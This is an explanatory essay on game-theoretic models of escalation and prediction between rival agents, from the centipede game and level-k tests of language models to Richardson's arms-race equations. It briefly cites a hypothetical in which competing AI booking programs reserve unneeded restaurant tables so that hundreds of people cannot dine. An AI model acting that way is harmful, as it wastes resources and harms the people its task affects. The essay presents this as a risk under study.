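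Deeper reasoning can be very expensive in an all-pay auction, where every bidder pays its bid but only the highest bidder gets the prize. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) uses a version in which a level-0 player bids 0 and bids rise with each level up to ten. Suppose the prize is worth 12 points and bids are whole numbers. Each agent bids 1 more than an agent one level below it, so two level-10 agents bid 10 each and together pay 20 points for a prize worth 12. Bids stop rising at level 12, because an agent that expects a bid of 11 cannot profit by outbidding it.

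These figures describe a first encounter. Once agents see what their rivals actually spent, they can move up through the same spending levels without reasoning any more deeply, so shallow reasoning delays the race but does not prevent it. In the first example, two level-1 agents that start at 10 units each drift up towards 20 by responding to each other.

### What people do in the centipede game

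In 1992, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey published experiments on the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to end the game. The game began with piles of 40 cents and 10 cents. On each turn, a player could take the larger pile and leave the other player the smaller one, or pass, which doubled both piles. Games allowed up to four or six moves, and one four-move version had stakes four times as high. Participants played repeatedly, each time against a different opponent.

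In the basic four-move game, the last mover can take $3.20 or pass and receive $1.60, so a selfish player takes. The player before, expecting this, takes $1.60 rather than end up with 80 cents, and the same reasoning leads the first player to take 40 cents at once. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026), which uses six-move centipede games to test language models, explains that passing is still tempting because a player who passes loses if the other takes next but gains if the game continues for one more step.

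The first player took the money immediately, as backward induction predicts, in only 37 of 662 games. This happened in 7 per cent of the basic four-move games, 15 per cent of those with high stakes and under 1 per cent of the six-move games. In 23 games, both players passed every time. Players became more likely to take the money as the end approached. In the basic four-move game, they took it 38 per cent of the time at the second move, 65 per cent at the third and about 75 per cent at the last.

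About a quarter of the players who reached the final move gave up half their money. A short horizon cannot explain this, because there were no later moves to foresee. McKelvey and Palfrey explained the players' behaviour by a small share of altruists and occasional errors. Against such opponents, even a selfish player with perfect foresight should pass at first. The first player earns about $1.06 on average by passing and then taking at the third move if the game gets that far, compared with 40 cents for taking at once. Backward induction therefore predicts people's behaviour in these experiments badly, but this does not show that people are unable to do it.

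*Limited Foresight Equilibrium* (Rampal, 2022) models games in which players may also be unsure how far their opponents see. In a three-move game from Jehiel's 2003 paper, players who see one period ahead and forecast correctly behave just as fully rational players would. Cooperation lasts longer if the second player expects the first player to behave the same way on both of the first player's turns, but that is a poor model of the first player.

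### How many steps language models take

The early chatbots ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 took no steps in the guessing game. Both guessed 50 in a three-player version reported in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025). Later models took more steps than most people. Teo cites a 2025 experiment in which leading models guessed around 18, which is between two and three steps from 50. Zhang and Sarkar cite a 2024 study of similar games, which found that reasoning-tuned models took about three steps and humans fewer than two.

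These estimates are uncertain because the guessing game is famous and its solution may have been in the models' training data. They also depend on the number from which the reasoning is assumed to start. The largest model Teo tested, an open model with 32 billion parameters, guessed 44.4 at every randomness setting, which is less than one step down from 50 but exactly two steps down from 100. *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation* (2026) objects that earlier studies tested whether language models play strategically without isolating how they do it.

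Zhang and Sarkar tried to avoid these problems by designing less familiar games in which each depth of reasoning has its own correct move. In one, players name a number from 50 to 70 and receive that many points, plus 24 for naming exactly two less than their rival or 8 for naming exactly one less. A level-0 player names 70, a level-1 player 68 and a level-2 player 66. Four language models played this game, the all-pay auction and two other games against rivals of different levels, so that the correct reply required one to ten steps of reasoning.

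When the researchers described the rival's level in the all-pay auction, three of the models made the correct bid in 88 to 93 per cent of trials. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so in 54 per cent but was never more than one step off. Across the four games, it almost always calculated each step correctly, and its mistakes came from taking the wrong number of steps.

The models did much worse at the auction when they had to infer the rival's level from 30 of its past bids. Even when the rival played consistently, they made the right bid in only 10 to 18 per cent of trials, although most of their bids were within one step of it. In a bargaining game, they were right less than 3 per cent of the time, and few answers were close. Against level-0 rivals, the models often identified the rival correctly but then reasoned several steps too far. In a contest of effort, a model that made this mistake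 could escalate against a rival that was not competing.

These models could therefore reason about as many steps ahead as the test measured, and their main difficulty was finding out how their rival reasoned. The result may not carry over to contests in which agents also have to work out what each action is worth, because Zhang and Sarkar's games give every payoff in a single line.

Repeated games test a different kind of foresight. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play ten-round cooperation games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, as one step of backward induction would predict. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people in similar experiments. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated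 in any round. Either complete backward induction or no foresight at all would produce that pattern, so an agent's choices alone may not reveal how far ahead it looks.

### When a short horizon calms a race

Suppose two agents in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma can see only the current round and the next, have never played before, and expect each other to retaliate. The threat of retaliation then keeps them from arming for eight rounds, as it would in a game with no known end. In round nine they can see the last round, and both arm. They finish with 26 points each, far more than the 10 they would get if fully rational.

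That cooperation would break down as the agents gained experience. After many games, they would learn that both arm in round nine whatever happens in round eight, so they would start arming in round eight. With more games, they would start in round seven, and eventually in round one, without either needing to look more than one round ahead. A short horizon therefore preserves cooperation only while the agents' forecasts are wrong, or if they cannot tell which round they are in, like Neyman's machines.

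Contests between AI agents would seldom have an agreed last round, although a race to build something first may have a finish line. A short horizon helps less when there is no known end, because there is no backward induction for it to block and patient rational agents can already keep the peace by threatening retaliation. It can still support restraint if the rival's response arrives within the horizon and the rival would want to carry it out, as in the example where the payoff from mutual arming was 1.8. If either condition fails, the agent has no reason to fear the response.

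Some costs come late even if the rival responds quickly. Suppose a new weapon brings its owner 3 units a year for two years, until the rival has built one too, and costs 1 unit a year to maintain for ten years. An agent that plans two years ahead expects to gain 4 units, so it builds the weapon. Over ten years, it loses 4. Two agents that both plan this way could repeat the mistake with every new weapon. When a race has no known end, planning only a short way ahead seems more likely to prolong it than to prevent it, unless the agents place a high enough value on having a calm rival.

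Competition would not necessarily make every agent look further ahead. *Three steps ahead* models agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma of uncertain length, in which an agent's foresight determines how long before the end it learns when the game will stop. Each agent also has some chance of detecting how far its opponent can see. Agents that look one step ahead can coexist indefinitely with agents that look three steps ahead, and they cooperate early in the game, provided the chance of detection is not too close to zero or one.

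## Why rivals may be unable to predict one another

An agent that plans ten moves ahead still needs to predict how its rival would respond to each one. Its best evidence is usually the rival's past behavior. If agents could always learn to predict one another from that evidence, prediction errors would be temporary, and the case for endless arms races would be weaker. Game theorists have proved that such learning succeeds under some conditions and fails under others, depending largely on what the agents believe before the first move.

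### Beliefs with a grain of truth

Suppose an agent starts a repeated prisoner's dilemma 99 per cent sure that its rival tosses a fair coin each round to decide whether to arm. It gives a 1 per cent chance to the rival's true strategy, which is to restrain itself until the agent arms and then arm in every later round. Both restrain themselves for the first ten rounds. A coin would produce that run once in 1,024 attempts, so Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, raises the agent's probability for the true strategy to 91 per cent. After 20 such rounds, it is above 99.9 per cent.

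Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that players in infinitely repeated games can learn to predict how play will unfold. The players know their own payoffs, start with beliefs about one another's strategies, and do whatever is best given those beliefs. If each player gives some weight, however small, to the strategies the others are really using, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth, they eventually predict the course of play accurately and end up close to a Nash equilibrium. A smaller grain means slower learning. An agent that gave the true strategy one chance in a million would need about 20 rounds to reach even odds, or about 20 years if each round is an annual military budget.

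The theorem offers only limited reassurance. The agent in the example learned what its rival does, but because it never armed, it could not learn that the rival would retaliate if provoked. A rival that always restrained would have left the same record. Accurate prediction can also keep a race going. If two agents begin a repeated stag hunt armed, and each is sure that the other will stay armed, both stay armed and their predictions are correct in every round.

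### Beliefs that leave out the truth

Nothing guarantees that an agent's beliefs will contain a grain of truth, meaning some weight on the strategy its rival actually uses. Even giving weight to a wide range of strategies can fail. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) shows that in many infinitely repeated games, if both players hold beliefs that are diverse in a particular sense and respond to them as well as they can, each chooses a strategy that the other was certain it would not use.

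The game of matching pennies illustrates how rivals can mispredict one another. Two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match while the second wins if they differ. Suppose each believes that the other is tossing a coin with some fixed bias, and starts by treating every bias as equally likely. After seeing six heads in ten rounds, the first player puts the chance of another head at seven in twelve, so it chooses heads with certainty. The second player makes a similar calculation and also chooses one side with certainty, so each is wrong to believe that the other is tossing a coin.

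The players could consider more strategies, including counting heads and responding to the count. But wider beliefs lead to different best responses, which the rival may again not consider possible. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, extended the result to a large class of repeated games. Roughly, no beliefs in these games can cover a wide range of strategies, let players learn which one a rival is using, and also include the best responses to those beliefs.

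Players can predict one another if they all expect the same equilibrium from the start, but then they have nothing left to learn. Copies of the same program may come close to this, since each can use its own reasoning as a guide to the other's. Programs from rival developers have less reason to assume that they start with the same expectations.

### Rational players who never learn

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, asked whether any starting beliefs or way of learning could avoid the problem. They changed the stakes in matching pennies. When both players show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and when both show tails, B buys A a milk shake. If A shows heads and B shows tails, A buys B a Coke, and if A shows tails and B shows heads, A buys B a bag of chips. The two players play once a day. Their tastes never change, but neither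 knows how much the other likes each prize.

If the stake were always a dollar, both players would know the equilibrium odds, half heads and half tails. With snacks as the stake, each player's equilibrium odds depend on the other's private tastes.

Suppose A expects tails from B and therefore settles on tails. If B is a good predictor, B foresees this and shows heads, so A's prediction was wrong. The same thing happens with any pair of definite choices. If both are to predict well, at least one of them must be choosing at random, and a rational player does that only when heads and tails are worth exactly the same to it. If B thinks A will show heads with probability 0.127, B's tastes have to satisfy this equation exactly:

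0.127 × (buying a cone) + 0.873 × (eating chips) = 0.127 × (drinking a Coke) + 0.873 × (buying a shake)

Each bracket stands for how much B likes or dislikes that outcome. On any given day, only finitely many histories of play are possible, so B's prediction can take only finitely many values. B's tastes could have been anything within a continuous range, so the probability that they balance exactly under any of those predictions is zero. At least one player is therefore always predicting badly.

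James Jordan had used this kind of argument in 1993 for players who care only about today. Foster and Young proved a version for players who also care about the future, to any degree. Their theorem covers two-player games in which one side's gain is almost exactly the other's loss, both players randomize over all their actions in every equilibrium, and each payoff includes a small private variation. If the players learn only from observed actions, at least one of them never learns to predict, meaning that its average squared error does not shrink to zero. Foster and Young claim only that this player's forecasts are substantially wrong for a positive fraction of the time, so it can still forecast well on many days. When the private variations can be of any size, every finite game has some chance of this failure, but the theorem does not specify how large that chance is.

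These players have unlimited computing power, so faster machines would not help them. Honest information about each other's preferences would help, because they could then calculate the equilibrium probabilities. But in a contest where one side's loss is the other's gain, neither has much reason to be honest.

The proof also assumes that players notice the slightest difference in value between two options. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* studies players who accept strategies that are nearly as good as the best. They keep testing their hypotheses about an opponent against its recent actions and replace any that fail. These players can choose at random between options that are only close in value, so the argument from exact equality no longer applies. Agents that fall slightly short of perfect rationality may therefore be easier to predict.

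### When an equilibrium is hard to find

Agents that know the whole game might calculate an equilibrium instead of learning. Children soon manage this in tic-tac-toe, which has 765 possible positions. Chess has roughly 10⁴⁷, and Galla and Farmer (2011) point out in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* that nobody knows what perfect play would be, despite a huge effort to find out.

The best known methods for finding an equilibrium take time that grows exponentially with the size of the game, according to *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016). The size grows quickly as players join. With ten players and ten actions each, there are ten billion possible outcomes, and a full table of everyone's payoffs has a hundred billion entries.

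Agents in a large and unfamiliar contest may be unable to work out an equilibrium, and they can't assume that their rivals have found one. Even an agent that finds one may not know what its rivals will do, because complicated games typically have many equilibria and a rival may be following a different one.

Finding an equilibrium is hard in large, complicated games, but a person can work out the equilibria of the prisoner's dilemma or the stag hunt by hand. Responding well to a rival is also much easier than finding an equilibrium. An agent that knows the odds of its rival's choices only has to calculate the average payoff of each of its own actions and pick the action with the highest. Failing to find an equilibrium also doesn't give an agent a reason to arm, since mutual arming is the equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma played once.

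### Strategies limited by computing power

In *Will AI Trade?*, Li and Deng (2025) study games in which computing power limits how complex a strategy can be. In their model, called the unfolding game, two agents each commit in advance to a sequence of actions that repeats forever, so neither can react to the other. An agent's computing power sets the length of the repeating part, and each agent receives its long-run average payoff. Li and Deng ask whether, as computing power grows without limit, the agents can choose patterns that leave each with almost nothing to gain by switching.

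If two agents play matching pennies, with 1 point for a win and 0 for a loss, and each repeats a 100-round pattern, the patterns line up the same way in every repetition. An agent that wins half the rounds or fewer could rewrite its pattern to win all 100, after which the other would want to rewrite its own. There is therefore no equilibrium, and making both patterns longer does not create one.

Now suppose one pattern lasts two rounds and the other three. Over six rounds, every position in the first pattern meets every position in the second exactly once. If the second agent plays heads, tails, tails, the first wins half the time by alternating heads and tails. Its best option is to always play tails, which wins two-thirds of the time. Switching therefore gains it one-sixth of a point per round, whereas one of the agents can gain at least half a point per round when the patterns are equally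 long. As the patterns get longer, the agents can choose them so that the possible gain from switching shrinks towards zero.

Li and Deng prove that two agents with almost equal and growing power can approach an equilibrium in every finite two-player game as long as their pattern lengths stay different. If the lengths are equal, the agents cannot do this in some games.

In the paper's more general theorem, stability depends on whether the largest number that divides both pattern lengths becomes negligible beside the shorter length, not simply on whether the agents have unequal power. That number is 1 for lengths of 100 and 101 but 100 for lengths of 100 and 200, so a rival with exactly twice the power causes the same kind of trouble as an equal. In matching pennies, the stronger agent could line up its longer pattern to win every round, and the weaker agent would then have reason to change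 its own.

These results require each agent to use its full power. If agents may choose shorter patterns, matching pennies has no equilibrium at any level of power, and one agent can always gain at least a third of a point per round by switching. An agent at least as powerful as its rival can match the length of any pattern the rival uses and, if it knows the pattern, beat it every time. This could motivate agents to acquire more computing power, but they cannot do so in the model, so the result does not establish that they would race for it.

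The model also leaves out true randomness because AI agents normally use pseudo-random numbers, which come from a fixed procedure. These numbers may work as well as truly random ones against a rival that cannot figure out the procedure.

### Learning that never settles

Agents in most real contests adjust as they go. Galla and Farmer simulated pairs of agents with a learning rule that approximates how people learn in experimental games. Each agent keeps a score for every action and chooses high-scoring actions more often:

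*x*ᵢ(*t*) = exp(*βQ*ᵢ(*t*)) / Σₖ exp(*βQ*ₖ(*t*))

*Q*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − *α*)*Q*ᵢ(*t*) + Σⱼ *Π*ᵢⱼ *y*ⱼ(*t*)

In the first formula, *x*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that the agent chooses action *i* in round *t*, and *Q*ᵢ(*t*) is that action's score. *β* sets how strongly the agent favours high scores. If two actions score 2 and 1, the agent chooses the higher-scoring one 73 per cent of the time when *β* is 1, but only 52 per cent of the time when *β* is 0.1.

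The second formula updates each action's score. It shrinks the old score by a fraction *α*, the rate of forgetting, and adds the average payoff the action would have earned in the latest round. *Π*ᵢⱼ is the payoff from action *i* when the rival chooses action *j*, and *y*ⱼ(*t*) is the probability that the rival chooses *j*. An agent with *α* = 0 weighs all rounds equally, while one with *α* = 1 considers only the latest.

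Galla and Farmer gave each agent 50 actions, drew the payoffs at random and then held them fixed. In some games, both agents settled on constant probabilities for each action. In others, the probabilities cycled or became chaotic. Chaotic behaviour follows an exact rule, with no element of chance, but tiny differences grow exponentially until long-range prediction fails. If an error doubles every round, an error of one part in a million ruins a forecast after about 20 rounds. Measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten rounds.

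Play tended to settle when the agents' interests were directly opposed and they forgot quickly, and to become chaotic when their payoffs were unrelated and they had long memories. In the most complex cases, an action could go almost unused for a long time, with a probability as low as 10⁻⁷², and then suddenly be played often.

A careful rival could exploit a cycle or simple chaos by finding similar past episodes and seeing what came next. In complex chaos, so many quantities vary independently that a close match almost never turns up. Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are therefore unlearnable by any method that relies on past data. They have not proved this, and it would not apply to a rival that could read the agent's program and current scores, because that rival could calculate the exact odds of each possible next move.

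Values of *α* and *β* fitted to people's behaviour suggest that human learning may also lie near or inside the chaotic region. But most of those experiments used games with only a few actions.

### The effect of more players

Sanders and colleagues extended this work to games with any number of players. For unrelated payoffs and a very large number of actions, they found that learning settles only if

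*α*/*β* > √(*e*(*p* − 1)),

where *p* is the number of players and *e* is about 2.718. The table shows what this means for agents with *β* = 0.01.

| Players | Minimum *α*/*β* for stable play | Forgetting needed per round | Rounds until a result loses half its weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 | 1.6% | 42 |
| 3 | 2.33 | 2.3% | 29 |
| 10 | 4.95 | 4.9% | 14 |
| 100 | 16.4 | 16.4% | 4 |

Two agents can settle into stable play while remembering results for dozens of rounds, but a hundred agents can do so only if they forget most of what happened more than a few rounds ago. When two agents' interests are directly opposed, so that their payoffs sum to zero, any amount of forgetting is enough for stable play. With three or more agents, chaos can persist if they forget only a little. When the agents' interests are aligned, a long memory leads to several points where play could settle, rather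 than to chaos, and this outcome also becomes more common as agents are added.

The result for large groups comes from mathematical analysis, because simulating them takes too much memory. The largest simulated games had five players with four actions each, and play settled more often than the analysis predicted. Sanders and colleagues attribute the difference to the small number of actions. Their model scales the payoffs so that an agent's choice of action matters about as much in a large group as in a small one. In a crowded market, each additional rival may matter less than the one before, which would weaken the effect.

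A better learning rule cannot fully solve this problem. *An Impossibility Theorem in Game Dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proves that in some games, no fixed rule for turning the players' current strategies into their next ones reaches an equilibrium from every starting point. Such a rule may still reach equilibrium in most games, or from most starting points.

### From unpredictable play to arms races

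The game of matching pennies describes an attacker choosing which of two servers to break into while a defender chooses which to watch. One wins and the other loses, so both try to be unpredictable. Deciding how much to spend on attack and defence is a different problem, because both sides can gain by spending less. Foster and Young's theorem applies to the choice of server but has little bearing on how much to spend.

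The chaotic games do not involve escalation either. Their agents choose from a fixed list of actions, so the odds of each choice may fluctuate forever without anyone's effort growing. A race can be very predictable under the same learning rule. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, with *α* = 0.01 and *β* = 0.05, two agents end up arming 99 per cent of the time and stay there. If they forget 25 times faster, they arm only 55 per cent of the time, because the gap between the two actions' scores stays too small to influence them much.

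In the stag hunt, the result depends on the agents' early level of trust. With the slower rate of forgetting, two identical agents that show restraint half the time at first end up arming almost always. If they start by showing restraint 80 per cent of the time, they end up doing so more than 99 per cent of the time. Both outcomes are steady and easy to predict.

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) raise a similar worry about AI systems trained on past data. The harder such a system exploits a pattern in other people's behaviour, the sooner they change that behaviour. In an imagined example, competing booking programs reserve restaurant tables that nobody needs, the restaurants' programs respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people cannot dine while tables stand empty. Trivedi and colleagues think the main risk is settling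 into a bad equilibrium, rather than failing to reach any equilibrium.

Random payoffs are also a poor guide to most real contests. In a random game, an agent's 17th action is no more similar to its 18th than to its 40th. In an arms race, spending 17 units usually has much the same effect as spending 18, so a rival that knows roughly what the agent will spend knows most of what it needs. Learning may be easier when similar actions have similar effects than it is in the simulations.

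The long-run average of play may settle even when play itself never does. In fictitious play, each player assumes that the odds of its opponent's next action match the frequencies of its past actions, and chooses its best response. In matching pennies, with one choice of starting beliefs, the first player shows tails three times, then heads seven times, then tails eleven times. The runs keep getting longer, and each player keeps forecasting roughly even odds even though its opponent's next choice is certain. But Foster and Young note that the overall frequencies converge to the equilibrium, which here is half heads and half tails. An outside observer could therefore predict a year's totals well while the players kept misjudging the next round.

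Knowing the average strength of a rival's attacks is not enough for a defender that one bad day could ruin. If the attacks usually need 10 units of defence but occasionally need 40, a defender that could foresee the bursts might hire extra capacity for those days, but one that cannot has to keep 40 units ready all the time. Unpredictability raises spending in this case, but the spending becomes a race only if it alarms the rival, and backups and spare servers may not.

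## Models of escalation and mutual fear

How far an arms race goes depends on how strongly the two sides react to each other and on what restrains them. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, modeled both factors with a pair of equations he first published in 1919.

### Rivals that react without looking ahead

Let *x* and *y* be the levels of arms that two rivals hold. In Richardson's model, they change over time as follows:

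d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The left side of the first equation is the speed at which the first rival's arms grow. The term *ky* is its reaction to the other's arms, and −*ax* is restraint, which arises because arms are expensive and people tire of paying for them. The term *g* is grievance. It drives arming even when the other side has no weapons, and it is negative if the first side is content. The second equation describes the other side in the same way.

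Richardson described his arms race equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think" (quoted in Smith, 2020, *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*). In the model, each side reacts to the other's current arms without planning ahead or trying to work out how its rival decides.

Arms stop changing when the right-hand side of both equations is zero, which happens at

*x* = (*bg* + *kh*)/(*ab* − *kl*) and *y* = (*lg* + *ah*)/(*ab* − *kl*).

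To see whether the rivals would return to this resting point after a disturbance, suppose the first adds one extra unit. The second eventually adds *l*/*b* units in response, and the first then adds *k*/*a* units for each of those, or *kl*/*ab* in all. The race is stable if *kl*/*ab* is below 1, or equivalently if *ab* > *kl*, because each round of reaction is then smaller than the last. If *kl* is larger than *ab*, each round is larger than the last and the race escalates without limit. The steady race in the opening section, in which each agent spent 10 units plus half of what its rival spent, corresponds to *a* = *b* = 1, *k* = *l* = 0.5 and *g* = *h* = 10.

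Grievance does not appear in the stability condition, so a race can escalate without limit even between rivals that bear each other no ill will. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, highlights this case. For example, if two contented agents each have a grievance of −1, restraint of 1 and a reaction of 1.2, they have an unstable resting point at 5 units each. They disarm if both start with 4 units but arm without limit if both start with 6, although neither wants anything from the other. Richardson thought that people often mistook this kind of defensiveness for aggression.

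Richardson tested the equations on the years before the First World War. The combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. When he plotted each year's increase against the level of spending, the points fell close to a straight line, though there were only four of them. The increase grew by about £0.73 million for every extra £1 million of spending. Smith adds that budgets can also grow exponentially for purely domestic reasons, such as pressure from arms manufacturers, or because both sides are responding to a third country. Later studies found little evidence of stable equations of this type. Military spending by India and Pakistan seemed to fit from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both acquired nuclear weapons.

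The equations are therefore more useful for working out the effects of a given strength of reaction than for forecasting budgets. They also address only the stability of an arms race, since they don't model the decision to attack. Richardson suggested that runaway growth could lead to war, though Smith points out that it could lead to bankruptcy instead.

### What happens as rivals multiply

In *Competitive Analysis of the Arms Race*, Šiljak (1976) gives the exact stability condition for any number of nations. It must be possible to assign each nation a positive weight so that its weighted restraint exceeds the weighted sum of the reactions its arms provoke in the others. If all the rivals are alike, each one's restraint must exceed the sum of its reactions to all the others.

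Suppose *N* equal rivals each have a restraint of 1 and a grievance of 1, and each adds 0.3 units of effort for each unit of effort by each rival. If restraint exceeds the summed reactions, so that 1 > 0.3(*N* − 1), each rival's effort settles at 1/(1 − 0.3(*N* − 1)).

| Number of rivals | Sum of each agent's reactions | Effort per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | settles at about 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | settles at 2.5 |
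| 4 | 0.9 | settles at 10 |
| 5 | 1.2 | runs away |

Any two of these agents alone would have a mild, steady race. When a fifth agent joins, the race among all of them escalates without limit, even though the fifth is no more hostile than the others.

This result assumes that an agent's reaction to each rival does not weaken as the number of rivals grows. If each agent reacted only to its strongest rival, effort would settle at about 1.4 however many rivals there were. Before the First World War, Britain aimed for a fleet as large as the next two navies combined. If agents similarly reacted only to their two strongest rivals, effort would settle at 2.5, even among a hundred agents. The pessimist's case therefore needs evidence that agents react to all their rivals.

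Alliances also help to restrain an arms race. Richardson assumed that allies stop reacting to one another's arms, and Šiljak proves that this cannot destabilise a stable race and tends to lower everyone's arms. In the example, four rivals that form two pairs settle at 2.5 units each instead of 10. Five rivals, whose race would otherwise run away, would settle if three of them allied against the other two, at about 3.5 units for each of the three and 4.1 for each of the two. But outsiders may react more strongly to a newly formed alliance. If the reaction between the two groups rose from 0.3 to above about 0.41, the race would run away again.

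If agents respond to their own costs at once but see their rivals' arms only after a delay, the stability condition stays the same, because each round of reaction takes longer but still shrinks or grows by the same proportion. With five rivals, effort eventually doubles about every 3.5 units of time if they see one another's arms at once, and about every 7.4 if they see them one unit late. The delay slows the race, though it can also keep agents arming after a rival has stopped.

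### Rivals that plan ahead

Simaan and Cruz (1975), in *Formulation of Richardson's Model of Arms Race from a Differential Game Viewpoint*, replaced Richardson's unthinking rivals with governments that plan. Each government observes the other's weapons and chooses its spending over time to get the best result it can, given that the other does the same. According to a companion paper, *Nash Equilibrium Strategies for the Problem of Armament Race and Control*, planners with quadratic cost functions behave according to equations with the same structure as Richardson's. An observer therefore could not conclude that two agents were failing to think ahead just because they followed such equations.

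How much governments arm depends heavily on what they can see. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw (1987), in *Perfect equilibrium in a model of competitive arms accumulation*, compared governments that can monitor each other's weapons with governments that must commit to a spending plan in advance. In both cases, each government wants a certain lead in weapons but dislikes the taxes that pay for them. Monitoring leads to smaller stocks because each government knows that if it buys another weapon, its rival will see it and buy more, which cancels part of the benefit.

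For example, suppose both governments want a lead of one unit. The penalty for missing that lead rises with the square of the gap, and the burden of spending rises with the square of the amount spent. Weapons wear out at 10 per cent a year, and the planners discount the future at the same rate. Each side then builds a stock of 50 units without monitoring, but only about 14 with it. Neither gets its lead in either case, but both spend far less with monitoring. This advantage disappears if the value of a lead rises linearly with its size, because a government then has no reason to adjust its spending to its rival's stock.

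A longer horizon without this kind of observation can make matters worse. *Short-term versus long-term military planning* (Bar-El, Kagan and Tishler, 2009) compares governments that plan one five-year period at a time with governments that fix their whole spending plan at the start. A weapon provides security for many years, while most civilian spending benefits people only once. The short-term planner ignores the weapon's later benefits, so it buys fewer weapons. If both sides plan for the long term, their extra weapons cancel out and their citizens lose the services the money could have bought.

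Bar-El and colleagues applied a version of the model to Israel and Syria, using data on budgets, growth and weapon prices. This version gave the following welfare scores over 25 years.

| Who plans for the long term | Israel | Syria |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 37.5 | 10.3 |
| Israel only | 43.1 | 6.9 |
| Syria only | 28.7 | 11.2 |
| Both | 31.1 | 7.9 |

Each country does better by planning further ahead, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. The choice of how far ahead to plan is therefore a prisoner's dilemma. The scores are calculated from assumed preferences and don't measure anyone's welfare, but the mechanism is plausible wherever weapons last a long time. A short horizon leads to less arming here because the benefits come late, whereas in the earlier example of a weapon with ten years of upkeep, it led to too much arming because the costs came late.

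Brito and Intriligator (1974), in *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race*, found a stable level of arms even in a model where planners did not know how effective weapons would be and the weapons' effects came with a lag.

### How much trust restraint needs

In the stag hunt of the opening section, restraint pays only if the rival restrains with a probability of at least 2/3.

Suppose an agent has *n* rivals that decide independently, and one armed rival is enough to make restraint fail, just as one deserter was enough to spoil the hunt for the ten hunters. If each rival holds back with probability *p*, all of them hold back with probability *p*ⁿ, which must be at least 2/3. The agent must believe that each rival will hold back with a probability of about 0.96 if there are ten rivals, and about 0.996 if there are a hundred.

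Both assumptions matter a great deal. If the rivals are copies of one program and always act alike, a 2/3 probability that they will hold back is enough, whether there are ten or a hundred. If an agent that holds back can withstand one armed rival out of ten but not two, the required probability for each rival falls from 0.96 to about 0.88. Defences that can withstand a single attacker can therefore partly substitute for better predictions. A poor model of the rivals is most dangerous when there are many of them, they differ from one another, and any one of them can do serious harm.

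### The fear of being attacked first

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described how two people's fear of each other can grow. A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, or because he thinks the householder expects him to shoot, and the householder can reason the same way. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) takes Schelling's account as its starting point.

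Schelling also built a formal model in which either side may attack because of a false alarm. Because each side knows this about the other, it is readier to attack, which gives the other more to fear. As a simplified illustration, suppose each side's chance of attacking is 5 per cent, for attacks made by mistake, plus half the chance it assigns to an attack by the other. Each side's chance of attacking then settles at 10 per cent. If each adds nine-tenths of the other's chance instead of half, it settles at 50 per cent, even though the chance of attacking by mistake is still 5 per cent.

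This is a problem of crisis stability, and it can remain after an arms race reaches equilibrium in Richardson's model. Two agents may have stopped building up arms years ago and still be ready to strike within seconds. As Baliga and Sjöström note, talking does not help much if the cause is a faulty warning system. More accurate sensors would help, as would more time to respond.

### How a small doubt spreads

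Baliga and Sjöström model doubt about the rival's preferences instead of doubt about the warning system. Two players each decide once whether to build new weapons. Building lowers a player's payoff by *c*, an advantage over an unarmed rival raises it by *μ*, and being unarmed against an armed rival lowers it by *d*. The table gives one player's payoffs.

| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
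| **Player builds** | −*c* | *μ* − *c* |
| **Player holds back** | −*d* | 0 |

Each player knows its own cost, *c*, but not its rival's. A player whose cost is below *μ* builds whatever its rival does. Any other player prefers not to build if its rival doesn't. A player that believes its rival will build with probability *q* builds if *c* is below (1 − *q*)*μ* + *qd*.

Suppose costs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, *μ* is 0.1 and *d* is 20. Only 1 per cent of players would always build. But a 1 per cent chance of losing 20 makes building worthwhile for anyone whose cost is below about 0.3, which is 3 per cent of players. A 3 per cent chance makes it worthwhile for anyone whose cost is below about 0.7, which is 7 per cent. The share then rises to 15, 31 and 62 per cent, and at the next step everyone builds. Mutual arming is the only equilibrium, even though 99 per cent of players would prefer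 to hold back if they were sure the other player would too.

Baliga and Sjöström prove that this happens whenever the distribution of costs meets their "multiplier condition", which is that *F*(*c*)*d* ≥ *c* for every possible cost *c*, where *F*(*c*) is the share of players whose cost is at most *c*. At every cost level, there are then enough players with lower costs to frighten a player at that level into building. The players are rational, and each knows that the other is. Jervis had attributed arms spirals partly to leaders' failure to understand them, but in this model the spiral is certain because the players understand it completely.

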